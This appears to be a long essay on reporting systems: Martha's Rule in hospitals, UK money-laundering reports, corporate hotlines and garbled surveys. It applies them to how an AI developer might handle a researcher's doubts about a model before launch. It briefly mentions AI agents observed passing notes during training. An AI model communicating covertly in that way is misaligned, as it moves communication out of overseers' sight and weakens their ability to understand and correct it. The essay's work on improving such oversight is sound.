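In March 2026, staff at 216 reporting hospital sites used Martha's Rule 156 times, less than once per site. The number may be low because the ordinary routes usually work, which would be good news. But a nurse who calls another team is also telling the ward's own doctors that they have missed something, and has to work with them the next day. Johnston (2026) reports in *NHS hails 'Martha's Rule' as life-saving after 12,000 staff raise concerns* that Martha's parents cite hierarchy and doctors' resistance to challenge as reasons staff need the route. The same hierarchy presumably discourages staff from using it.

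The 30% figure from MERIT is ambiguous too. Some of the patients the team never saw were probably already getting good care from their own doctors. Others may have met the criteria without anyone measuring it. But some staff surely saw the signs and waited, and a rule printed on a badge doesn't stop a nurse from worrying about how a tired surgeon will react if she calls.

Some hospitals therefore teach graded speech, a series of increasingly insistent phrases to use if the listener doesn't respond. In TeamSTEPPS, a training program from the US health and defense departments, the sequence is "I am concerned", "I am uncomfortable", "this is a safety issue". The nurse might say that she is concerned about the man's color, then that she is uncomfortable leaving him until the morning. If the doctor still doesn't act, she says that this is a safety issue. A colleague with the same training should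 recognize that phrase as a request to stop and deal with the problem.

The sequence suits uncertain people because the nurse can begin without deciding how serious the problem is, and she can raise the level without new evidence. The hypothetical AI researcher with three odd transcripts could say on Monday that she is concerned about them and, if nobody has rerun the test by Thursday, that she is uncomfortable about launching. But the phrases work only if the listener knows how he must respond to each one. To a manager who has never heard of them, "this is a safety issue" may sound like an accusation.

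The evidence that such training changes behavior is not strong. Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, randomly assigned practicing anesthesiologists to attend a workshop on speaking up either before or after a simulated operation in which colleagues did things that called for a challenge. Those who had already attended the workshop did not speak up significantly better than those who hadn't. Participants said they were held back by uncertainty about the issue, respect for the other person's experience and the repercussions they expected. Longer training across a whole team might do more than one short workshop. But teaching people what to say does little for someone who isn't sure she has a concern worth raising, and a rule that accepts worry as a reason to call at least addresses that uncertainty directly.

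### Why a rising count can be good news

In the 1990s, Amy Edmondson examined drug errors in eight nursing units at two hospitals. She expected to find fewer errors in units with better leadership and teamwork, but in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), she reported higher rates of detected errors in the better-led units.

The error rates depended partly on what staff were willing to reveal, so good leadership probably wasn't making nurses careless with drugs. Edmondson concluded that people in the better-led units felt safer discussing mistakes. A second researcher, who didn't know the error rates or the survey results, observed the units and ranked them by openness. His ranking closely matched the detected error rates. With only eight units, chance differences in their patients or drugs could have produced part of the pattern, but the independent observations make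 Edmondson's explanation considerably more convincing.

Such an effect could be large, because most harm to patients never enters a hospital's reporting system. For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), reviewers identified harmful events in the medical records of patients on Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled people. The inspector general of the US health department then asked the hospitals which of these events staff had reported. The systems had captured about 14%.

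Hospital administrators said that roughly six in ten of all the events went unreported because staff had not seen them as something to report. Another quarter were of a kind that staff usually reported but had missed this time. Fear was not the administrators' main explanation. They may be reluctant to mention it, but their answer is plausible. A nurse may regard a patient's bad reaction to a drug as an ordinary complication, much as the OpenAI staff who saw agents passing notes may have regarded the notes as an ordinary quirk of training.

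Suppose a hospital has 100 harmful events in a year and staff report 14 of them. The next year it has 80, and a new manager persuades staff to report 35% of them. The number of reports doubles to 28, even though harmful events fell by a fifth. A director who sees only the number of reports might discipline the manager, and staff would probably report fewer events the following year, which would make the hospital look safer.

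But a rising count can also mean that things are getting worse. To find out which, a hospital needs a separate measure, as airlines have in their flight data. It could have reviewers read a random sample of patient records every year.

### Examining a patient and examining a model

A doctor can listen to a patient's chest at once and have some blood results within the hour. The researcher's doubt about her model might take weeks to resolve, so false alarms take much more work. Under Martha's Rule, there are 5.4 calls for each change in care for a deteriorating patient. If each call takes two people half an hour, that is about five hours of work per useful call. If each concern about a model took two researchers two weeks, the same ratio would mean about 860 hours per useful concern.

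An AI developer could still copy the first visit. Two people from outside the team could read the researcher's three transcripts with her and rerun each task 100 times overnight. If the model abandons its correct answer in 5% of attempts at one of those tasks, they would have a more than 99% chance of seeing it happen again. This would help them decide whether the concern deserves the two weeks, though it would not explain the behavior.

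Nurses' accuracy is harder to copy. As Romero-Brufau and colleagues point out, nurses see the same patterns repeatedly and quickly learn what happened next. A nurse who worries about a gray-skinned patient often knows by the end of her shift whether she was right, but a researcher who worries about a model may never find out, so the researcher's instincts have had much less chance to improve. A developer that adopts this rule should plan for much less than 77% of its researchers' worries to be right.

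Hospitals can also act before they confirm a diagnosis. A doctor who suspects sepsis can start antibiotics at once and stop them if the tests come back clear. The closest equivalent for the researcher's model is delaying its launch, which will meet far more resistance.

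## Banks: passing on a suspicion and being released from it

Hospital nurses are allowed to call for help when they are worried, but a bank clerk in the UK who suspects a customer of money laundering must report it and can go to prison for not doing so. The clerk only has to tell the firm's nominated officer, the person appointed to receive such reports. This fulfils the clerk's legal duty, and the officer must then decide whether to tell the authorities.

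The rules come from the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 and cover banks and other businesses with a high risk of money laundering, such as law firms that handle property sales. The Law Commission recommends legal reforms in England and Wales, and its review *Anti-money laundering* (2019) explains how the rules work and how effective they are.

### What counts as a suspicion

In 2006, the Court of Appeal ruled that a person suspects something if he thinks there is "a possibility, which is more than fanciful" that it is true. He doesn't need reasonable grounds, but "a vague feeling of unease" is not enough. If this test applied to AI safety concerns, the hypothetical researcher's 20% suspicion about her three transcripts would easily meet it, but a colleague's unease about the launch would not.

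The duty covers the proceeds of any crime, however minor. An employee who suspects nothing can still break the law if he had reasonable grounds for suspicion. The maximum sentence is five years. Prosecutors had seldom brought such cases by 2021, according to Kingsley Napley's *Will the CPS' decision to update its guidance mean an increase in prosecutions* (2021). But new guidance had just allowed them to charge somebody even without enough evidence that laundering had taken place.

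Staff commit a separate offence, tipping off, if they reveal that someone has filed a report, or that an investigation is under way or being considered, and this is likely to prejudice an investigation. Prosecutions for tipping off are also rare, though *POCA Advisory Issue 3* (Clare and Clifford, 2026) discusses one that reached the Court of Appeal this year.

### One clerk's report

Suppose a café owner who normally pays in about £2,000 in cash a week pays in £9,000 a week for three weeks, and mentions to the clerk that the café has been closed for repairs. The clerk sends the nominated officer a short note with the customer's name, the amounts, the dates and the remark about repairs. The clerk doesn't have to work out where the money came from.

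The officer can see the customer's other accounts and past payments. She has to form her own view, so she can't simply forward the note or reject it because the clerk is inexperienced. If she finds that the owner has just sold a van for cash, she may reasonably close the case. If she suspects laundering, or has reasonable grounds to, she must file a suspicious activity report with the UK Financial Intelligence Unit, part of the National Crime Agency. She commits an offence if she doesn't.

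She finds no explanation and files the report. The next day the owner asks the bank to send £25,000 abroad. The bank could commit a laundering offence by moving money it suspects is criminal, so the officer holds the payment and asks the unit for consent. If the unit doesn't refuse within seven working days, the bank may go ahead. A refusal stops the payment for another 31 days, and a judge can extend that by months.

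Meanwhile, the clerk has to deal with an annoyed customer without mentioning the report. If the money is legitimate, the owner may be unable to pay his suppliers, so a false alarm hurts someone outside the bank. The clerk may never find out whether the suspicion was right. The tipping-off rule doesn't forbid all feedback, but a careful officer has good reason to tell the clerk very little.

### A lighter burden, and a penalty for silence

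The clerk's part may take ten minutes. He doesn't have to prove anything, argue with a manager or chase an answer, because the officer has the access to investigate and a strong personal reason not to lose the clerk's note. The clerk is still somewhat exposed, since the officer knows his name. The rule against tipping off the customer helps protect him because, as the Law Commission points out, a customer who heard about a report might guess who had sent it if only a few people knew about the transaction.

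A legal duty to report also gives a bank employee an excuse, because colleagues can hardly call him a troublemaker for doing what the law requires of all of them. If reporting were only invited, they might wonder why he chose to do it.

To include compulsion in the model of the decision to report, let *s* be the penalty an employee expects for staying silent about a suspicion that is correct, allowing for the chance that nobody finds out. The reporting threshold becomes

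(*c* + *f*) / (*h* × *b* + *f* + *s*).

With the starting values, the threshold is 36% when *s* is zero and 15% when *s* is 100. If the legal excuse also cuts the penalty for a false alarm from 20 to 2, the threshold falls to 5%. If *s* then rises to 1,000, the threshold drops below 1%, and the employee will report things he thinks are almost certainly innocent.

### How a heavy penalty can make reports useless

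Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, modeled how banks report suspected money laundering and how the government responds. A bank can pay to check a transaction, which gives a high or low signal of laundering that is often right but never certain. The bank then decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. The government can't see the signal, only whether the bank filed a report, and uses that to decide how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it proves laundering that the bank did not report, but never for reporting an honest customer.

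For each transaction, the bank compares the cost of filing a report with the expected fine for not filing one, which is the chance of laundering given the signal, times the chance that the government proves it, times the fine. If fines are very low, the bank doesn't check transactions, which saves money. If fines are moderate, it checks and reports only the high signals. If fines are high enough, leaving out even a low signal is too risky, so it reports everything. Takáts (2011) writes in the published version that "more reports can mean less information", because investigators can no longer tell which transactions the bank found suspicious.

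In an example with invented numbers, a bank handles 10,000 transactions, of which 100 are laundering. Its checks are right 90% of the time, so they flag 90 of the laundering transactions and 990 honest ones. A check costs 90p and a report £50. The authorities can investigate 500 transactions, and have a 10% chance of proving a laundering case that the bank did not report.

| Fine for a missed case | What the bank does | Reports | Share of reports that are laundering | Laundering found in 500 investigations |
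|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under £7,000 | Checks nothing | 0 | – | 5 |
| £7,000 to £446,000 | Reports flagged transactions | 1,080 | 8.3% | 42 |
| Over £446,000 | Reports everything | 10,000 | 1% | 5 |

The upper limit comes from the 8,920 transactions that the checks did not flag. Ten of them are laundering, so the chance that any one is laundering is about 0.11%. With a 10% chance of proof, the expected fine for not reporting one is about 0.011% of the full fine. Once the full fine passes £446,000, the expected fine is more than the £50 cost of a report. The bank then reports every transaction, at a total cost of £500,000, and the investigators do no better than if they had picked transactions at random.

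Surprisingly, the model implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government will investigate more harmful crimes harder, so the bank is already more likely to be caught if it fails to report one. If the chance of proof in the example doubled to 20%, the bank would start reporting everything at a fine of £223,000.

### Whether banks really cry wolf

Takáts found that American data fitted the model. Fines and reports both rose steeply from the late 1990s, while prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. But prosecutions could have fallen for other reasons, such as investigators moving to other work after the attacks of September 2001.

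European evidence is mixed. Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, found that reports had increased in most countries while the quality of information fell, because firms feared sanctions for not reporting. The Netherlands was an exception. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared Italian banks before and after inspections. The banks filed more reports afterward, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This result is consistent with Takáts's model, in which pressure helps up to a point, because Italian banks may not have reached that point. But it suggests that a rise in reports after a crackdown doesn't prove that banks are crying wolf.

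The Law Commission examined 536 requests for consent and 100 ordinary reports in the first independent analysis of its kind in the UK. It found that 15% of the requests and 13% of the ordinary reports did not meet even the low legal test of suspicion. Only about 53% of the requests and 32% of the ordinary reports gave reasonable grounds for suspicion. Some reports were rambling, and others left out essential facts. About 22% of the requests concerned less than £1,000.

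So most reports were legally justified, and UK banks were far from reporting everything. But a report can pass the legal test and still be useless to the police, and the researchers were unable to ask the police how useful the reports were. The Law Commission blamed unnecessary reports partly on fear of personal criminal liability and of criticism by regulators. It also found that people were confused about their obligations, which lower penalties alone would not fix.

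The number of reports has grown since then. The unit received 463,938 in the year to March 2018 and 866,616 in the year to March 2025, according to the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes*. Banks filed about 85% of the reports in the later year. The total has been roughly stable lately, and is below the 2021–22 peak of about 901,000 reported in The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds*.

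Requests for consent cause more strain because each one needs a quick decision. In February 2019 there were 4,000, twice as many as a year earlier, and the agency called this unsustainable. The IPA's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026), a newsletter for insolvency practitioners, gives a total of 57,666 for 2024–25, or about 4,800 a month. The unit has evidently continued to operate, and that year's requests helped deny suspected criminals a record £382.6 million.

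### Fees, forms, feedback and pooling

Takáts proposes lower fines, fine-free periods for banks that report well, and a fee for each report. The fee charges the bank for the attention its report takes away from others. With a £50 fee in the example, the bank would report selectively at any fine between £13,000 and £892,000. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole, which would preserve the incentive without making banks poorer on average.

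However, international assessors complained in 2018 that many parts of the UK economy reported too little, and a fee designed for large banks might put off a small law firm with one good report. A limit on the number of reports would force a bank to choose its most suspicious cases, but an important one might turn up after the bank had reached the limit.

A better reporting form may help more, because Takáts's result depends on the government learning so little from each report. Suppose the bank files all 10,000 reports but marks the 1,080 flagged ones. Investigators can start with those and find 42 cases again. Such graded reports work as long as a low grade protects the bank from a fine as well as a high grade does. If regulators punish banks for giving a laundering case a low grade, banks will soon give every report a high grade.

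The Law Commission recommended an online form that guides reporters to the essential facts, official guidance on suspicion, and regular checks on samples of reports. RUSI's *Kicking the Can Down the Road* described the Commission's review as lacking a bold plan. The Home Office's *Response to Law Commission review of the SARs regime* (2024) accepted 13 of the 19 recommendations at least in part. Almost 98% of reports in 2024–25 came through a new online portal. Another sample like the Law Commission's would show whether the reports are better than before.

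Banks could learn from feedback which reports the police can use. Two former detectives and a criminologist told the Law Commission that some reports had produced excellent results that the firms filing them never heard about. Police forces and other users rarely told the National Crime Agency what had been useful, so the agency often had little to pass on. The agency now publishes examples with the sensitive details removed, as in its *SARs Reporter Booklet* (2025). These can show a bank's reporting officer what a useful report looks like without warning a suspect, but they are less help to the clerk, who wants to know about the café owner.

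The same three experts preferred to explain the value of reports rather than reduce their number. A report that is useless alone may contain a phone number that connects two investigations. Suppose two banks serve the same 10,000 customers, 100 of whom launder money, and each bank flags people as accurately as in the example. If their errors are independent, both will flag 81 launderers and 99 honest customers. Someone reported by both banks then has a 45% chance of being a launderer, compared with 8.3% based on one bank's reports alone. Pooling helps only if the banks are selective, because a match means nothing when both report everyone.

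Some evidence suggests that suspicious activity reports are useful in aggregate. The UK government's *Economic crime plan 2 outcomes progress report* found that they had assisted in denying criminals £230.4 million in assets in 2022–23, or 36% of the total denied. But "assisted" is vague, and police might have found some of the money without the reports.

### When nobody has to report

Most AI safety concerns are raised voluntarily, and the person raising one usually risks more by speaking up than by staying silent. Crying wolf is therefore unlikely to be a problem for an AI developer that has only just opened a channel. Charging a fee for reports would be a mistake. In the model, adding 5 to the downside of any report raises the starting threshold from 36% to 43%, and the researcher with the three transcripts was already too unsure to report. A limit on reports would do similar damage, since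 she might save her one report for something more certain.

In *Economic Crime Plan launched*, a minister's speech of December 3, Hanson (2026) said the UK government was assessing whether it would be feasible to offer financial incentives to people who come forward about economic crime. Rewards make sense where people would otherwise stay silent, but they also attract weak reports, so they seem a poor fit for concerns that are hard to check.

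Forms, feedback and pooling all suit voluntary reporting, and a developer can give better feedback than a bank can. The researcher isn't accusing anybody, so telling her what a rerun of her test showed would rarely warn a suspect. Feedback also matters more to her than to the clerk, because no law requires her to report again if she hears nothing after her first report.

A developer could require staff to report a short list of clearly defined events, as OpenAI plans to. A general duty to report anything suspicious would be much riskier, because after an accident almost any oddity looks like reasonable grounds for suspicion. Under such a duty, the OpenAI staff who saw agents passing notes in May could have faced punishment for failing to guess what the notes meant. Employees who knew this would report every strange transcript to protect themselves.

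The hand-over is most worth copying, and it doesn't depend on compelling the researcher to report. The company could name an officer who must decide what to do about her transcripts and write down why. It could then tell her that she has done her part. It could also copy the time limit on consent, so that the launch can't go ahead until the officer has answered or seven working days have passed. With nine days left before the launch, this would cause little or no delay.

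But the bank's officer takes the clerk's note seriously partly because she could go to prison for ignoring it. An AI company's officer faces no such penalty, and he will annoy powerful colleagues whenever he asks for a delay. The company has to give him a reason to act, perhaps by having the board review the concerns he dismisses. If the board criticizes him only for dismissing concerns that turn out to be real, he will learn to pass everything on, as Takáts's bank does. The board should also review a sample of the concerns he passes on and ask why he thought they merited attention.

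## Company hotlines: what large numbers of reports show

UK bank staff must report a suspicion, but most people who contact a company hotline do so voluntarily. Hotlines became common in the United States after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required public companies to give employees an anonymous way to report doubts about accounting, and many companies now accept reports about almost anything.

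Much of the evidence about hotlines comes from NAVEX, which sells hotlines and software for handling reports. NAVEX benefits if hotlines look useful, but few other datasets are as large as its own.

### More reports, fewer lawsuits

Accounting professors Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied nearly two million reports to about 1,000 public companies, according to Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk*. NAVEX gave them the records without names or report text. They measured how actively a company used its hotline by how many employees reported, how much information those employees gave, and how often management followed up, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*.

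The professors gave their main results in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), two years before the study appeared in the *Journal of Accounting Research*. Companies one standard deviation higher on the measure had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. If the measure followed a bell curve, a company one standard deviation above average would be more active than about five in six companies.

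Companies with more active hotlines also paid less in government fines. Welch (2020) wrote in *The value of whistleblowing and hotline reporting* that even a modest increase in reporting "could result in up to $8 million in savings". But the study found only a correlation, and good management could produce both more active hotlines and lower fines even if the hotlines had no effect.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all companies are well managed, and each gets two reports per 100 employees and faces nine lawsuits. The other half are badly managed, and each gets one report per 100 employees and faces 11 lawsuits. The companies with more reports would then have 18% fewer lawsuits even if no report ever prevented one. In that case, persuading staff at a badly managed company to report twice as often would not reduce its lawsuits.

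Companies with more active hotlines were more profitable, and companies with weaker corporate governance were less likely to have active hotlines. Financial Advisor's *Whistleblowing can signal that your firm is doing something right* points out that profitable firms can also spend more on governance of every kind, including hotlines. Researchers can adjust for profits, but it is much harder to adjust for whether managers listen, and the measure of hotline activity partly reflects whether they do because it includes follow-up.

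On the other hand, serious problems should lead to both more reports and more lawsuits. Since Stubben and Welch found fewer lawsuits at companies with more reports, something must outweigh that effect, plausibly early warnings from employees. A company could test whether its hotline prevents lawsuits by promoting it in a randomly chosen half of its offices and comparing later legal claims. Until somebody does this, the study is good evidence against treating a high number of reports as a bad sign, as Edmondson's hospital research was, but weak evidence that hotlines prevent lawsuits.

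### What a typical hotline receives

NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organizations received in 2025. The median organization received 1.65 reports per 100 employees, a record, and the middle 80% of organizations ranged from 0.3 to 13.6. NAVEX leaves out organizations with fewer than ten reports in the year, so the true median is probably lower.

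The number also depends on what a company counts. Organizations that recorded only web and phone reports had a median of 1.06 reports per 100 employees, while those that also recorded emails, conversations with managers and other sources had a median of 2.36. Both figures are far below those of the six nuclear plants described earlier, which received between about 140 and 1,000 condition reports per 100 employees in 2000. Plant workers report oil and missing labels as part of their job, whereas most employees presumably think a hotline is for serious accusations.

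At the median organization in NAVEX's data, 55% of reports were anonymous. Safecall (2026), another hotline company, reports 56% for its own cases. Across all reports in NAVEX's data, the share is about 28%, calculated from how common each type of report is and how often people make it anonymously. Large organizations have lower rates of anonymity and contribute many more reports, which lowers the overall share. In the older records that Stubben and Welch studied, 71.5% of reporters gave their names (Welch and Stubben, 2020, *Throw out your assumptions about whistleblowing*).

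At the median organization, 31% of anonymous reporters logged back in at least once to check for messages, up from 26% the year before but below a peak of 36% in 2019. In 1979, NASA's analysts reached about 70% of the pilots they wanted to phone. The comparison is imperfect because some anonymous reporters had no questions to answer, but a company that relies on messages can expect to lose touch with most anonymous reporters.

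The median time to close a case rose from 21 days to 28. The typical case closed in under ten days at only 11% of organizations. The hypothetical researcher with three odd transcripts and nine days before launch would therefore need an unusually fast company to close the case in time.

### Why investigators confirm fewer anonymous reports

A substantiated report is one that an investigation finds at least partly true. At the median organization, investigators substantiated 50% of named reports and 34% of anonymous ones. People report different things anonymously than they do under their own names, so this gap may not mean that anonymous reports are worse.

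| Type of report | Share of all reports | Anonymous | Substantiated | Median days to close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace civility | 7.9% | 43% | 48% | 31 |
| Discrimination | 5.6% | 40% | 32% | 32 |
| Data privacy | 5.3% | 8% | 74% | 26 |
| Retaliation | 1.2% | 31% | 16% | 35 |
| Product quality and safety | 0.7% | 18% | 69% | 36 |
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 0.4% | 7% | 83% | 16 |

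An investigator can often settle a data privacy report by checking who opened a file. A discrimination report may depend on what a manager was thinking, and people report discrimination anonymously five times as often as data privacy problems. If investigators substantiated named and anonymous reports equally often within each of NAVEX's 24 types, the mix of types alone would give rates of about 54% for named reports and 49% for anonymous ones. The subject of the reports therefore seems to explain roughly five of the 16 percentage points between NAVEX's rates of 50% for named reports and 34% for anonymous ones. This estimate is crude because NAVEX's rates are medians across organizations and its types are broad.

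The difficulty of investigating anonymous reports could explain the rest. Suppose that 60% of named reports and 60% of anonymous reports are true. If investigators can confirm five out of six true reports when they can question the reporter, they would substantiate 50% of named reports. If they did equally well with the 31% of anonymous reporters who return, but confirmed only 45% of the true reports from those who don't, they would substantiate 34% of anonymous reports. These rates match NAVEX's figures, even though the example assumes that anonymous reports are true as often as named ones.

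NAVEX excludes cases that investigators close for insufficient information, which should remove some of the hardest ones. But an investigator who finds nothing and has nobody to ask could easily record the case as unsubstantiated instead. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026), a theoretical paper on Britain's health service, similarly discusses files in which concerns that nobody investigated look the same as ones that somebody investigated and rejected.

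Investigators may also believe anonymous reporters less. Secondhand reports, in which employees pass on what they have heard from others, provide some evidence that assumptions about the reporter matter. *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (Stubben and Welch, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) says managers were 47.7% more likely to substantiate secondhand reports than firsthand ones. *Leaders Find Hearsay More Credible Than Firsthand Reports* (Harvard Business Review, 2025) describes secondhand reports as nearly twice as likely to be substantiated.

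One explanation is that people rarely report other people's minor complaints to a hotline. However, *Not just hearsay and rumor* (Stubben, Burris and colleagues, 2024) also describes experiments in which managers tended to suspect firsthand reporters of acting in their own interest. Substantiation rates therefore partly reflect what managers think of the people who report.

Some anonymous reports probably are worse, since a person with a grudge risks less by making one, but the 16-point gap can't show how many. The figures for web reports are a reason not to read too much into the gap. At the median organization, 71% of web reports were anonymous, compared with 50% of phone reports, yet investigators substantiated a larger share of the web reports (39% against 33%).

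### Whether an anonymous option brings in more reports

In *Intentions to Report Questionable Acts*, Kaplan and Schultz (2007) gave 90 evening MBA students three invented cases and asked how likely they would be to report each one, on a scale from 1 to 7. Some students could report to management or to the internal audit department. The others could also use an anonymous hotline run by an outside company. The analysis covered the 73 students who correctly answered a question about the background material.

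Adding the hotline lowered the average intention to report to management from 5.6 to 4.8. This could be a loss, because a manager can ask a named employee more questions. Kaplan and Schultz also concluded that the hotline lowered intentions to report across all channels, since even the intention to use the hotline was lower than the intention to report to management had been without it.

That conclusion is doubtful, because the students rated each channel separately. If one employee with access to both channels gives management a 7 and the hotline a 1, and another does the reverse, each channel averages only 4, although both employees are extremely likely to report somewhere. To find out whether a hotline increases or reduces reporting, researchers have to ask participants whether they would report at all.

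The third case is close to a gray-area concern. A support worker overhears consultants call the results of a system test terrible. The problem would delay the installation and lose their firm a bonus. When he asks later, the consultant in charge says the tests went great and he must have misunderstood. Students with all three channels rated management 5.8 and the hotline 2.6. In the other two cases, which involved apparent fraud by the employee's own boss, they slightly preferred the hotline.

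Perhaps people would rather discuss a technical doubt with someone who understands it. But the case also differed in who was under suspicion. The support worker could go to his own supervisor, who had done nothing wrong, and students thought he would suffer much less from giving his name than the employees in the fraud cases would. The researcher's manager isn't suspected of fraud either, but he has already called her transcripts noise, so an anonymous option might help her more than it would help the support worker.

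Experiments in which people's decisions affect their pay are more convincing than questions about imaginary cases. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018), in *Whistleblower Protection*, used a laboratory game to test legal protection for people who report. Protection increased reporting of real misconduct, but unfounded claims gave prosecutors less reason to investigate. They did not test anonymity in that comparison, but it could cause the same problem if it makes unfounded reports safer. The best reason to offer an anonymous option is still that some people will use nothing else, though these experiments don't measure how many.

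### What silence does to the next report

Little direct evidence shows whether employees who get no answer report again. The closest large study, *The effect of bureaucratic responsiveness on citizen participation*, uses data on 399,364 cases from FixMyStreet, a website where people in Britain report problems such as potholes and broken street lights to their local council. It found that people whose first report succeeded were 57% more likely to send a second than people whose first report did not. For example, if 20% of the unsuccessful group reported again, about 31% of the successful group would.

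This is a correlation too. People who live in a well-run town may both get their potholes fixed and feel more attached to local affairs. Success here also means getting the pothole fixed, so the study can't show how a resident would react to a prompt and polite explanation of why the council won't fix it. Many gray-area concerns should end with that kind of answer. People who report potholes also don't usually have to worry that doing so will hurt their chances of promotion, as employees who raise concerns might.

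Even so, the result fits the model of the decision to report. Suppose the researcher thinks that half of true reports lead to action. After hearing nothing about her first report, she lowers her estimate to one in five. Her threshold for the next report rises from 36% to 63%. This could happen even if the company had rerun her test, found a harmless formatting error, and not told her.

Faults in a hotline can stop reports from reaching the company. *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020) investigated how company hotlines work in practice. According to a ProMarket account of an earlier version, a fifth of firms had obstacles such as a disconnected phone line, a bouncing email address or a link to the wrong website. Most firms responded promptly once a report got through. A company can find and fix such faults with little effort by sending itself a test report every month.

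### Where a technical doubt would end up

Almost half of the reports in NAVEX's 2025 data concerned workplace conduct, such as rudeness, harassment and pay. Product quality and safety made up 0.69%. At typical reporting rates, a company with 5,000 employees would get about 80 reports a year. Probably only one every year or two would concern product quality or safety, so the people who read the reports would have almost no practice with technical doubts.

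The people who read hotline reports might also not know how to classify a product safety concern. NAVEX has a category called "Other" for reports that fit nowhere else, which have included complaints about feral cats in the parking lot and too few snacks. The researcher's three strange transcripts could easily be put there too. If the reader did recognize a product safety concern and closed the report in the median time of 36 days, the researcher would get her answer almost four weeks after launch.

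Hotlines are also set up to deal with people's conduct. Among substantiated reports about workplace conduct, 62% ended with somebody being disciplined or leaving the company. NAVEX's list of outcomes includes training, policy changes and referral to someone else, but not rerunning a test. An employee who knows how hotline reports usually end may hesitate to report a worry about a colleague's work, even if she only wants someone to check the data again.

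Welch and Stubben found, however, that reports with few details were particularly useful for avoiding lawsuits and fines. Compliance officers offered them an explanation based on experience, which was that some employees send a vague report to see who responds and reveal much more once they find someone they trust. The researcher could do the same, writing only that she has a concern about a pre-launch test and asking to speak to somebody who knows how such tests work, though the conversation is much easier to arrange if she gives her name.

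Substantiation rates are a poor way to judge a channel for technical doubts. NAVEX considers a high rate generally a good sign because it suggests well-informed employees and effective investigations. But if 100 researchers each report a concern that is 20% likely to be real, and investigators get every case right, the rate will be about 20%. The easiest way to raise that rate to NAVEX's overall median of 44% would be to discourage most of the researchers from reporting. A developer would learn more by tracking how many concerns it resolved before the relevant launch, whether or not they turned out to be real.

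## Garbled answers and matched reports: protecting people in small teams

Anonymity does little to protect the hypothetical researcher if only five people have read her three odd transcripts and she has already argued with her manager about them. A neutral recipient such as NASA could delete the details that identify her, but the company would then have little to check.

Two other designs address this problem. In a garbled survey, an organization asks everyone the same sensitive question and records some "no" answers as "yes", so a recorded "yes" never proves that a particular person reported. In an information escrow, an intermediary keeps a report sealed until someone else files a matching one. The best evidence on both designs is about harassment, and they suit gray-area concerns less well.

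### How garbling works

In randomized response, a method from 1965, each person secretly rolls a die. Anyone who rolls a 1 or 2 answers "yes" whatever the truth is, and everyone else answers honestly. Someone who sees a "yes" can't tell whether the die required it.

The weakness is that the respondent controls the die. A nervous employee who rolls a 1 can still say "no". If enough people do this, almost every remaining "yes" is a real one and the protection is gone. Chassang and Zehnder (2024), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, argue that where people fear retaliation, randomized response is therefore no better than asking directly. They favor hard garbling, in which the survey system itself changes answers, and which outperformed direct questions in their laboratory experiments. In an earlier version of the paper (2019), they concluded that hard garbling should keep working after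 people learn how the survey operates.

The organization can still estimate how many people really said "yes". Let *r* be that share, *q* the chance that the system turns a "no" into a "yes", and *y* the share of recorded "yes" answers. The system records every real "yes" and a fraction *q* of the rest, so

*y* = *r* + *q* × (1 − *r*)

which rearranges to

*r* = (*y* − *q*) / (1 − *q*).

Suppose an AI developer asks 40 staff whether they have seen a worrying test result that nobody has followed up. With *q* at 0.2, the system records 14 "yes" answers, or 35%. About eight of the 40 answers would be "yes" automatically, which leaves about six among the other 32. The formula therefore gives an estimate of (0.35 − 0.2) / 0.8, or about 19%.

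With so few people, the estimate is rough. If the 40 are a random sample of a larger workforce, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 37%. If they are the whole group, only the flipping is random and the error is about 7 points. If the system instead chooses exactly eight people in advance and records "yes" for them whatever they say, the error falls to about 3 points, because the number of automatic answers no longer varies by chance.

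Before any leak, the manager would think any given employee 19% likely to have said "yes". If the answers leaked, that would rise to 54% (19% divided by 35%) for an employee with a recorded "yes". This protects employees only partly, but if the manager punished everyone with a recorded "yes", almost half of them would be people who had said "no". If the system flipped half of all "no" answers, the 54% would fall to 32%, but the standard error for a sample of 40 would rise from about 9 percentage points to about 16.

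Garbling also makes answering "no" less safe, since the system may record it as "yes" anyway. An employee whose true answer is "yes" therefore gives up less safety by saying so.

In the model of the decision to report, a survey reduces *c*, the downside of any report, to roughly zero because everyone has to answer. With the other starting values unchanged, an employee answers "yes" to a direct question if she thinks her concern is at least 29% likely to be real. If garbling cuts the penalty for a false alarm to 54% of what it was, that threshold falls to 18%. The researcher, who puts the likelihood at 20%, would therefore answer "yes" only to the garbled question.

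### The experiment in Bangladesh

In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) tested hard garbling at two plants of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. Interviewers surveyed 2,245 workers by phone outside working hours, asking whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year.

The researchers randomly assigned roughly half the workers to be asked directly and the rest to have their answers garbled, with the system setting two of every ten answers to "yes" in advance. Interviewers explained the garbling before asking and promised workers that if they answered "yes", "you won't be the only one saying YES". To build trust, interviewers first had a longer, friendlier conversation with some workers in each group. With others, they left out the questions about the worker's team and supervisor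 so that a leaked answer would be harder to trace.

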